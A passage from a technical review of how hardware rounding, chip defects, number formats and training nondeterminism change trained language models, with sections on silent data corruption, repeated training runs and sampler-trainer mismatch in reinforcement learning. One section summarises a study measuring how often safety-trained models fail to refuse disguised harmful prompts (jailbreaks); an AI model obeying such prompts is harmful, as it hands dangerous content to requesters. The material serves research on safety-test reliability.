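Hickmann and Bradford, who first probed the V100, concluded that it adds the running total last and rounds to nearest. Khattak and Mikaitis found that it adds the running total together with the products and cuts off the extra bits. They also found that NVIDIA's units round to nearest when the output is FP16 instead of FP32, so the rounding mode depends on the output format. They simulated each account and compared it with a V100 on 100,000 random FP16 inputs. Hickmann and Bradford's version gave a different result from the chip on 55.4% of them, a version based on Khattak and Mikaitis's own earlier tests on 22.5%, and their refined model on none.

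The random comparisons revealed an odd feature that the earlier tests had missed because none was designed to detect it. On a V100, adding two products of 2^(−23) to 2.25 gives 2.25 + 2^(−22) if the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but 2.25 if it came from 1 × 2.25. The unit leaves the product of 1.5 × 1.5 in a form that requires shifting the small terms one place less, which preserves their last bit.

Accounts of AMD's chips have also conflicted. One earlier study reported that the MI100 keeps three extra bits, while Khattak and colleagues found that it adds each block exactly. Another earlier study gave 31 bits for one step on the MI300, but its published code used 32, which matches the newer result. These disputes concern only the last few bits, but a simulator with the wrong rules cannot predict a chip's exact output.

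### Do two chips of the same model agree?

The evidence suggests that copies of the same chip give identical results for matrix multiplication. Khattak and Mikaitis found identical behaviour even across some different products, such as the L40S and a small laptop-class GPU of the same generation. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* reports inference runs in dozens of setups. Results were nearly always the same to the last bit as long as the settings stayed fixed, and differences between setups were consistent. Atomic additions are a likely exception, because their timing may vary from one copy of a chip to another.

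*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of separate machines. Fifteen healthy machines from a cloud provider ran the same computation, using a compiler that fixed the order of every instruction, and all gave the same results. The provider relies on this agreement to find defective hardware. One of its tests is a small training run with known correct results, and a machine fails if its results differ.

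A safety test result from one H100 should carry over to another healthy H100 that runs the same kernels on the same batches, but a different GPU model may round differently.

### Silent data corruption

A defective chip can return a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The cause may be ageing, radiation or a manufacturing defect that testing missed, and some defects appear only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits in stored data but cannot detect a mistake made during a calculation.

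According to Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs, so it had roughly one such interruption per 400 GPU-years. Its count leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so the true rate of corruption is probably higher.

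To study how faulty chips affect training, Ma and colleagues trained models on fifteen machines that had failed the cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine doing identical work, so any difference between the two was due to the defect. Such machines are rare, and researchers can't choose where or when they fail, so three studies from 2026 instead inserted errors into training on working GPUs: *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues), *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao), and *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues).

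| Study | Models | Source of the errors | Where they entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-style models with 16 or 32 layers; fine-tuning of Mistral 7B | Real defects | Wherever the machine failed |
| Tyagi and colleagues | GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million weights; 7,664 runs | Error patterns from simulated defects in the H100's circuit design | Layer outputs and gradients on one of 16 GPUs |
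| Altenbernd and colleagues | LLaMA-style, 60 million to 1.3 billion weights | Chosen flipped bits | Inputs to matrix multiplications on a single GPU |
| Xia and colleagues | Two models with 124 and 135 million weights | Four random flipped bits in each of 100,000 values, at 1% of steps | Outputs and gradients of individual components in one layer |

### Which errors do visible harm

The harm from a flipped bit depends mainly on which bit it is. In a BF16 value of about 0.02, flipping the last fraction bit changes the value by less than 1%. Flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0, multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if that bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if it was 1. Flipping bit 2 therefore changes 0.02 to 0.32, and flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 7 × 10^36. In Altenbernd and colleagues' first experiment, only flips in exponent bits measurably changed the loss,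 the measure of how badly a model predicts text.

The studies differ on which stage of training is most sensitive to errors. Each training step runs the model forward to make predictions, then works backward to compute the gradients. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass mostly faded, while some in the backward pass raised the size of the gradient from about 2 to as much as 10^19. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the final weight gradients did little harm, while errors in layer outputs and in the gradients passed between layers did more.

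The number of GPUs accounts for at least part of this. Tyagi and colleagues averaged the weight gradients over 16 GPUs, only one of which was faulty, so most errors shrank to a sixteenth of their size. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, so there was no averaging to shrink the errors. They point out that averaging doesn't protect against an infinite value. Training software commonly scales an oversized gradient down to a set limit by dividing by its size. If that size is infinite, the division turns every gradient into zero, so one faulty GPU could waste a whole step's work on thousands of others.

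The number format affects whether a fault crashes a run or lets it finish with a changed score. If the concern is hidden damage, a crash is better because people would notice it. For the smaller GPT-2 model, crashes rose from 16.7% of runs in FP16 to 26.9% in BF16 and 41.9% in FP8, while the share of runs that finished with a clearly changed score fell from 11.0% to 6.3% and 0.5%. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to a narrower range in the lower-precision formats, but that cannot be right for BF16, which has a much wider range than FP16. They also rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its finished runs had the most uniform scores, but that ranking excludes crashes.

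### Normal loss, different weights

Ma and colleagues found that 2.9% of the values computed in the forward pass of the attention layers were wrong on their worst machine, while the same test found no errors on three others. Some wrong values were off by factors of hundreds, yet the total error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of the gradients' size. Every defective machine produced almost the same loss curve as its healthy partner, even though the weights of the two machines' models steadily diverged.

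One machine computed everything correctly for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift too. Most machines drifted at similar speeds, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly puts training on a different path, and that training itself then widens the gap. The drift may not show up in the loss, which averages over many predictions, because very different sets of weights can produce the same average.

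A model with different weights is not necessarily worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a set of maths questions, a defective machine produced a model with 36.8% accuracy, against 37.2% for the healthy machine. The two models gave different answers to 42% of the questions. Changing only the random seed on the healthy machine changed 57% of the answers, so the defect changed fewer answers than an ordinary change to the training order. Repeated training runs show that rounding differences on healthy chips can also change the course of training.

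One exception was a machine whose loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on another task, and its finished model answered every question wrongly. Other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered, so whether the defect ruined the model depended on when the jump happened.

Tyagi and colleagues did find that faults can damage a model even when its loss looks normal. They tested the larger GPT-2 model on filling in missing words in children's stories and on working out what a pronoun refers to. Models whose weights had drifted while their loss stayed close to normal throughout training scored lower on both tests than models trained without faults. So did models whose loss had jumped and recovered.

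An attention layer compares a "query" from each token with "keys" from earlier tokens to determine which of them to draw on. Xia and colleagues found that errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other components caused bigger jumps in the loss that faded, so a large jump is a poor guide to lasting harm.

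### How well detection works

Standard training software skips an update if the loss becomes "not a number", the code for an undefined result. Tyagi and colleagues found that this check kept many FP16 runs from crashing. It does not catch errors that leave every number finite, including those that cause the slow drift.

Checksums are a more sensitive method. The software adds extra rows and columns to a matrix multiplication, and these must agree with the result if the arithmetic was correct. However, Ma and colleagues found that checksums could not reliably detect the errors on their defective machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that those defects lay outside the matrix units. If so, experiments like theirs, which flip bits only inside matrix multiplications, miss an important kind of real fault.

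Altenbernd and colleagues' own detector monitors the updates to the weights. It flags a step when

ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG).

Here ΔR is the change since the previous step in the size of the largest group of updates, μ is the average such change early in training, and ΔG is the rise in the size of the gradient. The constant α sets the sensitivity. The software repeats any flagged step. For the model with 1.3 billion weights, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating flagged steps brought it back to 3.26, with a slowdown of about 1%. Fault-free runs produced no false alarms at the chosen sensitivity. However, the trial used faults chosen for their large effect and switched the fault off during the repeated step. A permanently defective chip might make the same mistake again. Small errors that only shift the weights can also pass below the threshold, by design.

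To catch the quiet errors in queries and keys, Xia and colleagues compute those values twice and compare short fingerprints of the results. Elsewhere they use checks that need less computation. The full set of checks slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% on models with 0.6 and 1 billion weights, and kept the results close to fault-free training. Computing the values twice also assumes that the fault is temporary and does not affect both computations in the same way. Ma and colleagues suggest a spare set of machines that repeats the work of a different part of the cluster at each step. Repeating the work on different hardware would expose even a permanent defect, provided that healthy chips produce exactly the same results.

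### What this means for safety results

The four studies measured loss, gradients, weights and ordinary task scores, but not refusals or any other safety behaviour. Most of their models were small and trained only to predict text, so they had no refusal behaviour to damage. No one has tested whether a defective chip is more likely to damage safety training than general ability.

The injection studies also cannot show how often real faults do harm, because the researchers chose the fault rates. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their tests as stress tests, with rates well above those reported for real systems. Between 57% and 76% of Tyagi and colleagues' runs finished with a score within 1% of normal, but that share would change with a different mix of faults. At their lowest rates, up to one affected step in a hundred, scores were indistinguishable from normal. Ma and colleagues used machines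 with real defects, but only defects that the provider's tests had caught.

Developers run safety tests after training, so the tests examine weights that already include any damage from a hardware fault during training. The results may not hold, however, if a defective chip later serves the model. Altenbernd and colleagues cite work by Sun and others in which random bit flips during inference significantly degraded language models' output, and larger models were no more resistant. A safety test on healthy hardware would not reveal this degradation.

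## Repeated training runs: how much nondeterminism changes the learned model

Researchers measure how much ordinary rounding on healthy chips changes a trained model by running one training recipe many times and varying only one source of randomness. For example, they fix the seeds for the starting weights and the order of the data, but let the GPU add numbers in whatever order is fastest. Any differences between the finished models then come from the hardware and its software. Another group of runs varies the seeds instead, and a control group fixes everything, so its models should be identical.

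Researchers then compare the models' weights, average accuracy and churn, which here is the share of test examples on which two models give different answers.

### Varying one source at a time

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained an image classifier 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with varied seeds. Later studies of similar networks found standard deviations about a tenth as large. Morin and Willetts may have swapped the labels for accuracy and loss, because their figures for the loss, 0.0030 and 0.0035, are close to what the later studies found for accuracy.

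They concluded that GPU nondeterminism matters more than the seeds. Their experiment cannot show this, because they never varied the seeds on a deterministic GPU. The ratio of their two standard deviations of accuracy, 74%, also doesn't mean that the GPU caused 74% of the variation. When sources of variation are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add, and the ratio of the variances is only 55%.

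Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared sources of nondeterminism by training a 14-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, with 100 runs for each row of the table. They made cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels, deterministic when testing other sources.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Churn |
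|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random crops and flips of training images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Nondeterministic cuDNN kernels | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Each source of nondeterminism alone produced almost as much variation as all of them together. For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed one first-layer weight by the smallest amount FP32 allows. A small language model was just as sensitive. Two copies disagreed on 17.3% of predictions when their starting weights were completely different and on 17.7% when those weights differed by one bit.

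The pattern also holds for a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured churn of 14.68% when only the tooling (hardware and software) varied and 14.89% when only the seeds varied. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.1 percentage points in both cases. Because the effects are not additive, removing only one source of randomness makes little difference.

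Zhuang and colleagues also trained models on Google's TPUs, which are deterministic by design. Fixing the seeds then removed all variation in accuracy. In one test, they put the whole training set into a single batch, so the order of the images would not have mattered in exact arithmetic. Models trained with different orders still disagreed, because the TPU added the gradients in a different order, which changed the rounding.

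These studies measure how much runs vary on one type of chip, not whether models trained on different types differ systematically. Pietrowski, Gajda and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Impact of GPU Uncertainty on the Training of Predictive Deep Neural Networks*, using four CPUs and eight types of GPU with the same starting weights and cuDNN turned off. They later retracted the paper. One network, which predicted the next frame of a video, had ended with a loss of about 0.077 on CPUs and 0.011 on GPUs, but when they repeated the work in PyTorch the gap disappeared and only a minor dependence on hardware remained. They suspect a bug in Chainer, the library they had first used.

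Models with different weights can still behave in nearly the same way. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times to sort scientific papers by subject, using the citations between them. Only a single nondeterministic addition step could vary between runs, but every run produced different weights. All the models reached a similar loss, and their outputs differed from those of a deterministically trained model by only about four parts per million on average. The network had two layers and trained for just ten epochs (passes through the data), so small differences had little opportunity to grow.

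### How training amplifies a tiny difference

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights w a short way downhill on the loss L:

new w = w − η × ∇L(w),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, and ∇L is the gradient. Suppose two copies of a network differ by a tiny amount δ in one direction. The slope is slightly different at the two points, so the copies take slightly different steps. Afterwards the gap is about

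new δ = (1 − ηh) × δ,

where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. In a gentle valley, h is positive and ηh is below 2, so the gap shrinks. On a ridge, h is negative and the gap grows, because the slope pushes the two copies apart. The gap also grows in a valley so steep that ηh is above 2, because each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −1, for example, the gap grows by 10% per step. A gap of 5 × 10^(−10), about the size of a one-bit change in Summers and Dinneen's network, would reach 0.05 after 193 steps, or about two epochs of CIFAR-10 at their batch size. The curvature is made up, but the real divergence was about as fast. In one pair of runs that started one bit apart, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.3 after the second and 10.4 after the third, though both models ended at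 about 90%.

A linear model's loss has a single lowest point, so training moves both copies toward it. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in linear models, no test prediction changed. The variation returned when they added a single hidden layer.

The formula holds only while the gap is small, and it does not predict how fast the runs diverge later. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that the gap did not grow exponentially, as it would if the growth factor were constant. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, changed the copy slightly and then trained both in exactly the same way. After training, they measured how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. This rise is called the barrier, and a high barrier means that the runs have settled in different low-loss regions.

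Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a high barrier, while changes made just 0.5% of the way through produced much lower ones. After the halfway point, only a very large change, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, had any effect. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so Kwok and colleagues tried rearranging the neurons to match. The barriers remained, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

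Summers and Dinneen found that the start of training was not especially sensitive, which seems to contradict this. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, and the final accuracy still varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. But Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights only once, while Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on for the rest of training. A nondeterministic GPU is more like the second case because it can round differently at every step, so making only the first few epochs deterministic would probably not reduce the variation much.

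Fine-tuning, including most refusal training, starts from weights that are already trained. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were generally far more stable than untrained ones. However, longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable in two language models, the early BERT and the more recent OLMo.

### Why average accuracy barely moves

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images. Every run gives the same answer on 9,000 of them and has an even chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. Two runs will then differ on about 500 images, or 5% of the test set. Their total scores will usually differ much less, because most gains and losses cancel. The standard deviation of the number of correct answers is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16 images, which is 0.16% of the test set.

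Real classifiers can come close to these figures. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times for 64 epochs each, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149%. In 128-epoch runs, two models with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the images. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 caused almost as much disagreement (5.14%).

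### The case that the variation is harmless

Jordan argues that most of the variation in accuracy comes from the limited size of the test set, and that the models hardly differ in quality. To test this, he split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves. If some runs produced better models, a run that did well on one half should also do well on the other. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02%.

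Errors on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the models classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the models would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. If errors were independent across the whole test set, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145%, close to the observed 0.149%. Jordan estimates from the small difference that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033%. If so, when someone trains many models and keeps the one with the best test score, that model's advantage is mostly due to chance.

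This is strong evidence about average accuracy on images like those in the training set. Jordan found two exceptions. The first was fine-tuning the large version of BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.08%, ten times as high as for the smaller version. The second was testing on unfamiliar kinds of images. Classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034% on similar photographs but 0.257% on sketches. The second exception matters for safety because testers often use unusual prompts designed to get around a model's training.

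### Subgroups and individual decisions

Zhuang and colleagues argue that a stable average can hide instability in parts of the data. In their experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy on a single class was up to 4 times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and up to 23 times on CIFAR-100. Independent errors explain much of this. Each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 has a hundredth of the test images, so its accuracy should vary about ten times (√100) as much as overall accuracy. The 23 is also the maximum over 100 classes, estimated from ten runs, and would be above ten by chance alone.

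Zhuang and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs of celebrities, varying both the seeds and the tooling, so the results do not show the effect of hardware nondeterminism alone. The standard deviation of the classifier's accuracy on older people was 3.3 times that for the whole dataset. Its rate of missed positives among men varied 4.6 times as much as the overall rate. Only 0.8% of the training photographs were positive examples of men, so this rate probably depends on few test images as well.

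The subgroup figures therefore do not refute Jordan's statistics, but average accuracy is often the wrong thing to measure. In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) imagine a lender that trains a model to predict credit scores. Training it repeatedly would give each applicant a range of scores. Two applicants' ranges may overlap, so that some of the models tell them apart and others do not. The lender uses only one model, and an applicant it wrongly rejects is not helped by another applicant's better luck. When errors are independent across people, the average stays steady even though each person's outcome is left to chance.

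Cooper, Frankle and De Sa add that people can analyse seeded randomness with probability theory, but that this is not guaranteed to work for hardware nondeterminism. One reason for caution is that when Shanmugavelu and colleagues repeated sums using only atomic additions on NVIDIA GPUs, the errors did not follow a normal distribution.

Results on individual prompts often matter in safety testing too. A person looking for dangerous instructions needs only one prompt that works, and a developer fixing specific failures needs to know which prompts caused them.

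### Refusals in language models

One experiment on language models does separate the effects of hardware nondeterminism from those of seeds. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with published billion-weight models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, using three seeds for each. They gave every model the same safety training with at least two further seeds, then collected 20 replies from each resulting model to each of 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request. For each prompt, they measured how often each model failed to refuse, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. They corrected for the random sampling of replies, so a correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of refusals.

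For one dataset, they also repeated a model's pretraining twice with its original seed. The two reruns started from identical weights, saw the data in the same order and used the same kind of hardware and software, so only GPU nondeterminism could make them differ before safety training.

| What the two models had in common | Correlation of non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
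| The same pretraining seed, hardware and software, but separate runs | 0.851 |
| The same pretraining seed, but different hardware and software | 0.839 and 0.842 |
| The same pretraining data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation between models' refusals by 0.171. GPU nondeterminism alone lowered it by 0.134, almost four-fifths as much. Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed therefore gives a model whose refusals match the original's only slightly better than a new-seed model's do. Chang and colleagues could not reliably detect any further difference from moving to different hardware and software. Even models trained on different data had an average correlation of 0.779, because some prompts are hard for every model to refuse and others are easy.

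The main weakness is that the result rests on two reruns of one small model. The published margins of error show how the figures might change with other prompts, not with other models. The program that judged the replies also missed many refusals. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies by hand, models from the same pretraining run still agreed with each other more than models from different runs did.

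This variation arises only when someone trains again, so copying the finished weights avoids it. A developer who repeats pretraining cannot assume that the new model will refuse the same prompts, even with the same seed and type of GPU. Across all 25 datasets, if a model failed to refuse a prompt at least nine times in ten, a second copy from the same pretraining run did so too in 75.0% of cases, compared with 60.9% for a model with a new pretraining seed.

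Average refusal rates also varied between seeds by more than Jordan's account can explain. A single model's average non-refusal rate typically differed from the average for its dataset by 3.44 percentage points. If the outcomes on 3,212 prompts were independent, the standard deviation could be at most 0.5 / √3,212, or 0.9 points. The models must therefore differ in how readily they refuse prompts in general, or at least whole groups of related prompts. This fits Jordan's finding that runs vary more on unfamiliar inputs.

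Safety training added little variation in which prompts a model refused. Models from one pretraining run stayed at 0.985 even though their safety training had used different seeds. Other kinds of fine-tuning can have a larger effect on the average. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models five times each with different seeds. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, one Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. They did not test hardware nondeterminism separately.

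Findings differ somewhat on which seeds matter in language models. Chang and colleagues found that sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, did not make two models' refusals more alike. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained seven small models and found that the starting weights affected the loss considerably, while randomness later in training had little effect. Seven runs are too few to compare two sources of variation reliably, and models with similar losses can still give different answers.

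Run-to-run variation also affects research on what happens inside models. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a study by Nasermoghadasi of 146 internal features, patterns of activity that researchers try to link to a concept or behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. The same paper reviews recent work on how reinforcement learning changes a model's internals and finds no study that compared the claimed changes with the differences between repeated runs.

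Chang and colleagues measured only refusals, so their results do not show how much hardware nondeterminism affects reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded to score well) or emergent misalignment (behaving badly in many situations after training on a narrow task). They also do not show whether larger models vary as much. Repeating pretraining at that scale takes a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues report that other researchers pretrained a model with 7 billion weights ten times, and each run took about 15,000 GPU hours.

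## Experiments that change the precision of training

The repeated training runs varied only the seeds, the hardware or the order of additions. Other experiments change the number format. In pretraining, researchers test whether a model trained mostly in 4-bit precision is as capable as one trained in 8-bit or 16-bit precision. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own replies, precision can determine whether training works. It can also make the saved model behave differently from the one developers tested.

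### Pretraining with 4-bit numbers

In each training step, a linear layer needs three matrix multiplications, which compute the layer's output, the gradient that goes back to the previous layer, and the gradient of the layer's weights. A 4-bit recipe rounds the inputs of all three to FP4. Plain rounding to so few values harms training, so NVIDIA's recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* adds several safeguards.

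With block scales, the same weight can round to different values in the forward and backward passes of training. This can happen if the software groups numbers in the direction it reads them, because the forward pass reads the weight matrix along its rows and the backward pass along its columns. The gradient is then computed for a slightly different function from the one that produced the output. NVIDIA avoids this by giving each 16-by-16 square of weights a single scale, so each weight rounds to the same value in both passes.

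Stochastic rounding stops small gradients from disappearing. FP4 has no value between 0 and 0.5, so ordinary rounding turns a scaled gradient of 0.2 into 0 every time. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 40% of the time and into 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.2. NVIDIA uses stochastic rounding only for gradients.

One very large number makes the scale coarse for its whole group. A Hadamard transform spreads out such outliers by replacing the numbers in a group with their sums and differences. For example, it can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which FP4 stores easily. Transforming both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged.

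Even with these measures, training diverged when NVIDIA ran every linear layer in FP4. The last few layers caused the problem, so the recipe keeps some layers in BF16.

NVIDIA compared its 4-bit, 12-billion-weight model with a version trained in FP8 on the same 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of training and just over 1.5% higher near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, it scored 62.58% against 62.62% for the FP8 model. The 4-bit model's average was slightly higher in mathematics (86.88% against 86.20%) and lower in coding (56.67% against 59.52%). NVIDIA trained one model in each format, and repeated runs of the same training recipe also differ, so chance may explain differences of this size.

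*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit training recipes with BF16 on an 8-billion-weight model and a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router picks a few groups of weights, the "experts", to process each token. The best recipe reduced the loss gap, but the 8-billion-weight model still diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer ran in FP4. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Short tests can therefore reveal that a recipe is unstable but cannot show which stable recipe is best.

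Researchers at the chipmaker AMD have tested the other 4-bit format, MXFP4. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* that some rounded weights kept jumping between two neighbouring values while their master weights barely moved. Moving those master weights onto the rounded values halved the remaining loss gap. The team simulated 4-bit arithmetic on chips that don't support it. For *Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) used chips that multiply 4-bit numbers directly.

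| Study | Model size | Training tokens | Compared with | Result of 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Loss just over 1.5% higher |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Loss less than 1.2% higher |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (experts) | 1 trillion | BF16 | Loss less than 0.81% higher |
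| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion (experts) | About 2 billion | BF16 | Loss 0.2% higher |
| Cim and colleagues | 8 billion | Until a target score | FP8 | 8–9% more tokens needed |

The 0.2% gap comes from a run hundreds of times shorter than the others with known lengths, so it says little about long training.

The studies disagree about whether randomness helps training. NVIDIA found stochastic rounding essential, but Cim and colleagues found that training failed to reach its target when they used stochastic rounding with all three multiplications in MXFP4. Training also failed with a Hadamard transform that used random signs, but succeeded with one that used fixed signs. MXFP4 alone can't explain these failures, because Wang and colleagues used both random methods with it successfully. However, they combined the two methods, while Cim and colleagues tested each separately. Cim and colleagues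 warn that 4-bit recipes may not transfer to other models.

These studies report loss, training speed and, in some cases, capability tests, but none compared refusals or any other safety behaviour. Chang and colleagues found that repeating pretraining on the same kind of GPU changed which prompts a model refused after safety training. Changing the number format would probably change refusals at least as much, even if average capability scores match.

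### When rounding errors all point the same way

Rounding errors usually cancel partly, because some are positive and others negative. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) traced a failure in which the errors did not cancel. For more than two years, users had reported that the loss of small GPT-2 models suddenly exploded when the models were trained in BF16 with flash attention, a popular memory-saving way to compute attention.

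An attention layer outputs a weighted average of numbers from earlier tokens. Before normalizing, the software gives the highest-scoring token a weight of exactly 1, so two tokens that tie for the highest score both get 1. Adding two BF16 numbers of similar size often gives a total exactly halfway between two BF16 values. The rounding rule for halfway cases would round about half of these totals up and half down. In the failing model, however, most of the numbers were negative, and small contributions from other tokens pushed the total just past the halfway point, so it rounded to the more negative value.

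In one case the exact total was −4.70399. The neighbouring BF16 values are −4.6875 and −4.71875, and their midpoint is −4.703125. The total was slightly closer to −4.71875, so it rounded to that value. Errors like this pushed the weights in a similar direction step after step until training failed.

Computing the affected sum in FP32 prevented the explosion. A small change to the attention formula also prevented it by keeping every weight below 1, though the change has no effect in exact arithmetic. Qiu and Yao confirmed this on two sizes of GPT-2 but studied only one type of failure. Their result shows that a tiny error can have a large effect if training repeats it in the same direction, which also happens in reinforcement learning.

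### Why the sampler and the trainer disagree

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a set of problems and receives a score, called a reward, for each. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring replies more likely and those in low-scoring replies less likely. Developers usually use two programs. The sampler, an inference engine such as vLLM, writes the replies quickly. The trainer computes how likely each token was and updates the weights.

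The sampler and the trainer load the same weights, but their sums round differently because they use different kernels and because the sampler generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole reply at once. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. The sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely next token was a colon followed by a line break. Most differences were much smaller, but in another model's training, the two programs' probabilities for a few tokens differed by a factor of almost 2.7.

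Training and inference results differ more in mixture-of-experts models because a tiny change can make the router pick a different expert. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found only rounding-sized differences in an ordinary model. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but some were very large, especially when the training and inference programs had picked different experts in many layers.

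A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible replies. Let π be the trainer's policy and μ the sampler's. The basic training rule follows the average of

R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

over replies y drawn from π, where R(y) is the reward. In practice the replies come from μ. If the sampler writes a certain reply twice as often as the trainer would, that reply counts twice as much as it should. The data are then off-policy, meaning that they come from a different policy from the one in training. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) derives a limit on the resulting bias in the gradient.

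Importance sampling corrects the bias in principle by multiplying each reply's contribution by π(y) / μ(y). It works poorly for long replies because a reply's ratio is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If every token's probability differed by 0.1% in the same direction, the ratio for an 8,000-token reply would be about 3,000. Most differences partly cancel, but a few extreme ratios can still dominate an update. Developers therefore cap the ratios or drop the replies with the most extreme ones, which brings back some bias.

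Yu and colleagues show that the ratio for a single token is

p + (1 − p) × e^ε,

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). With ε = 0.1, the ratio is 1.05 for a token with a probability of 50% but only 1.001 for one with 99%. The same numerical disturbance therefore distorts training much more where the model is unsure. They cap the ratio more tightly for confident tokens, and this gave the best average maths scores of the methods they tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

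*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "deployment gap" that importance sampling does not remove. Training improves the model as the training engine computes it, but the public uses the model through an inference engine, and the weights that work best in one may not work best in the other.

### Using FP16 or matching the arithmetic exactly

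Qi and colleagues blame the mismatch on BF16's coarse steps and recommend FP16, whose steps are eight times finer. They tested this on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should be able to raise the model's accuracy on these problems to nearly 100%.

With BF16, a standard method, GRPO, reached 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before performance collapsed. The most stable importance-sampling correction reached 95% and scored 34% on AIME 2024, a maths competition. With FP16 for both sampling and training, the model reached 99% and scored 39% on AIME. FP16 also helped a 14-billion-weight model, mixture-of-experts models and a model from another family.

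The number format can determine whether training succeeds even when it makes little difference to a model's test score. Qi and colleagues tested the original model on AIME 2024 with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and it scored 22.6% in BF16, 20.1% in FP16 and 22.3% in FP32.

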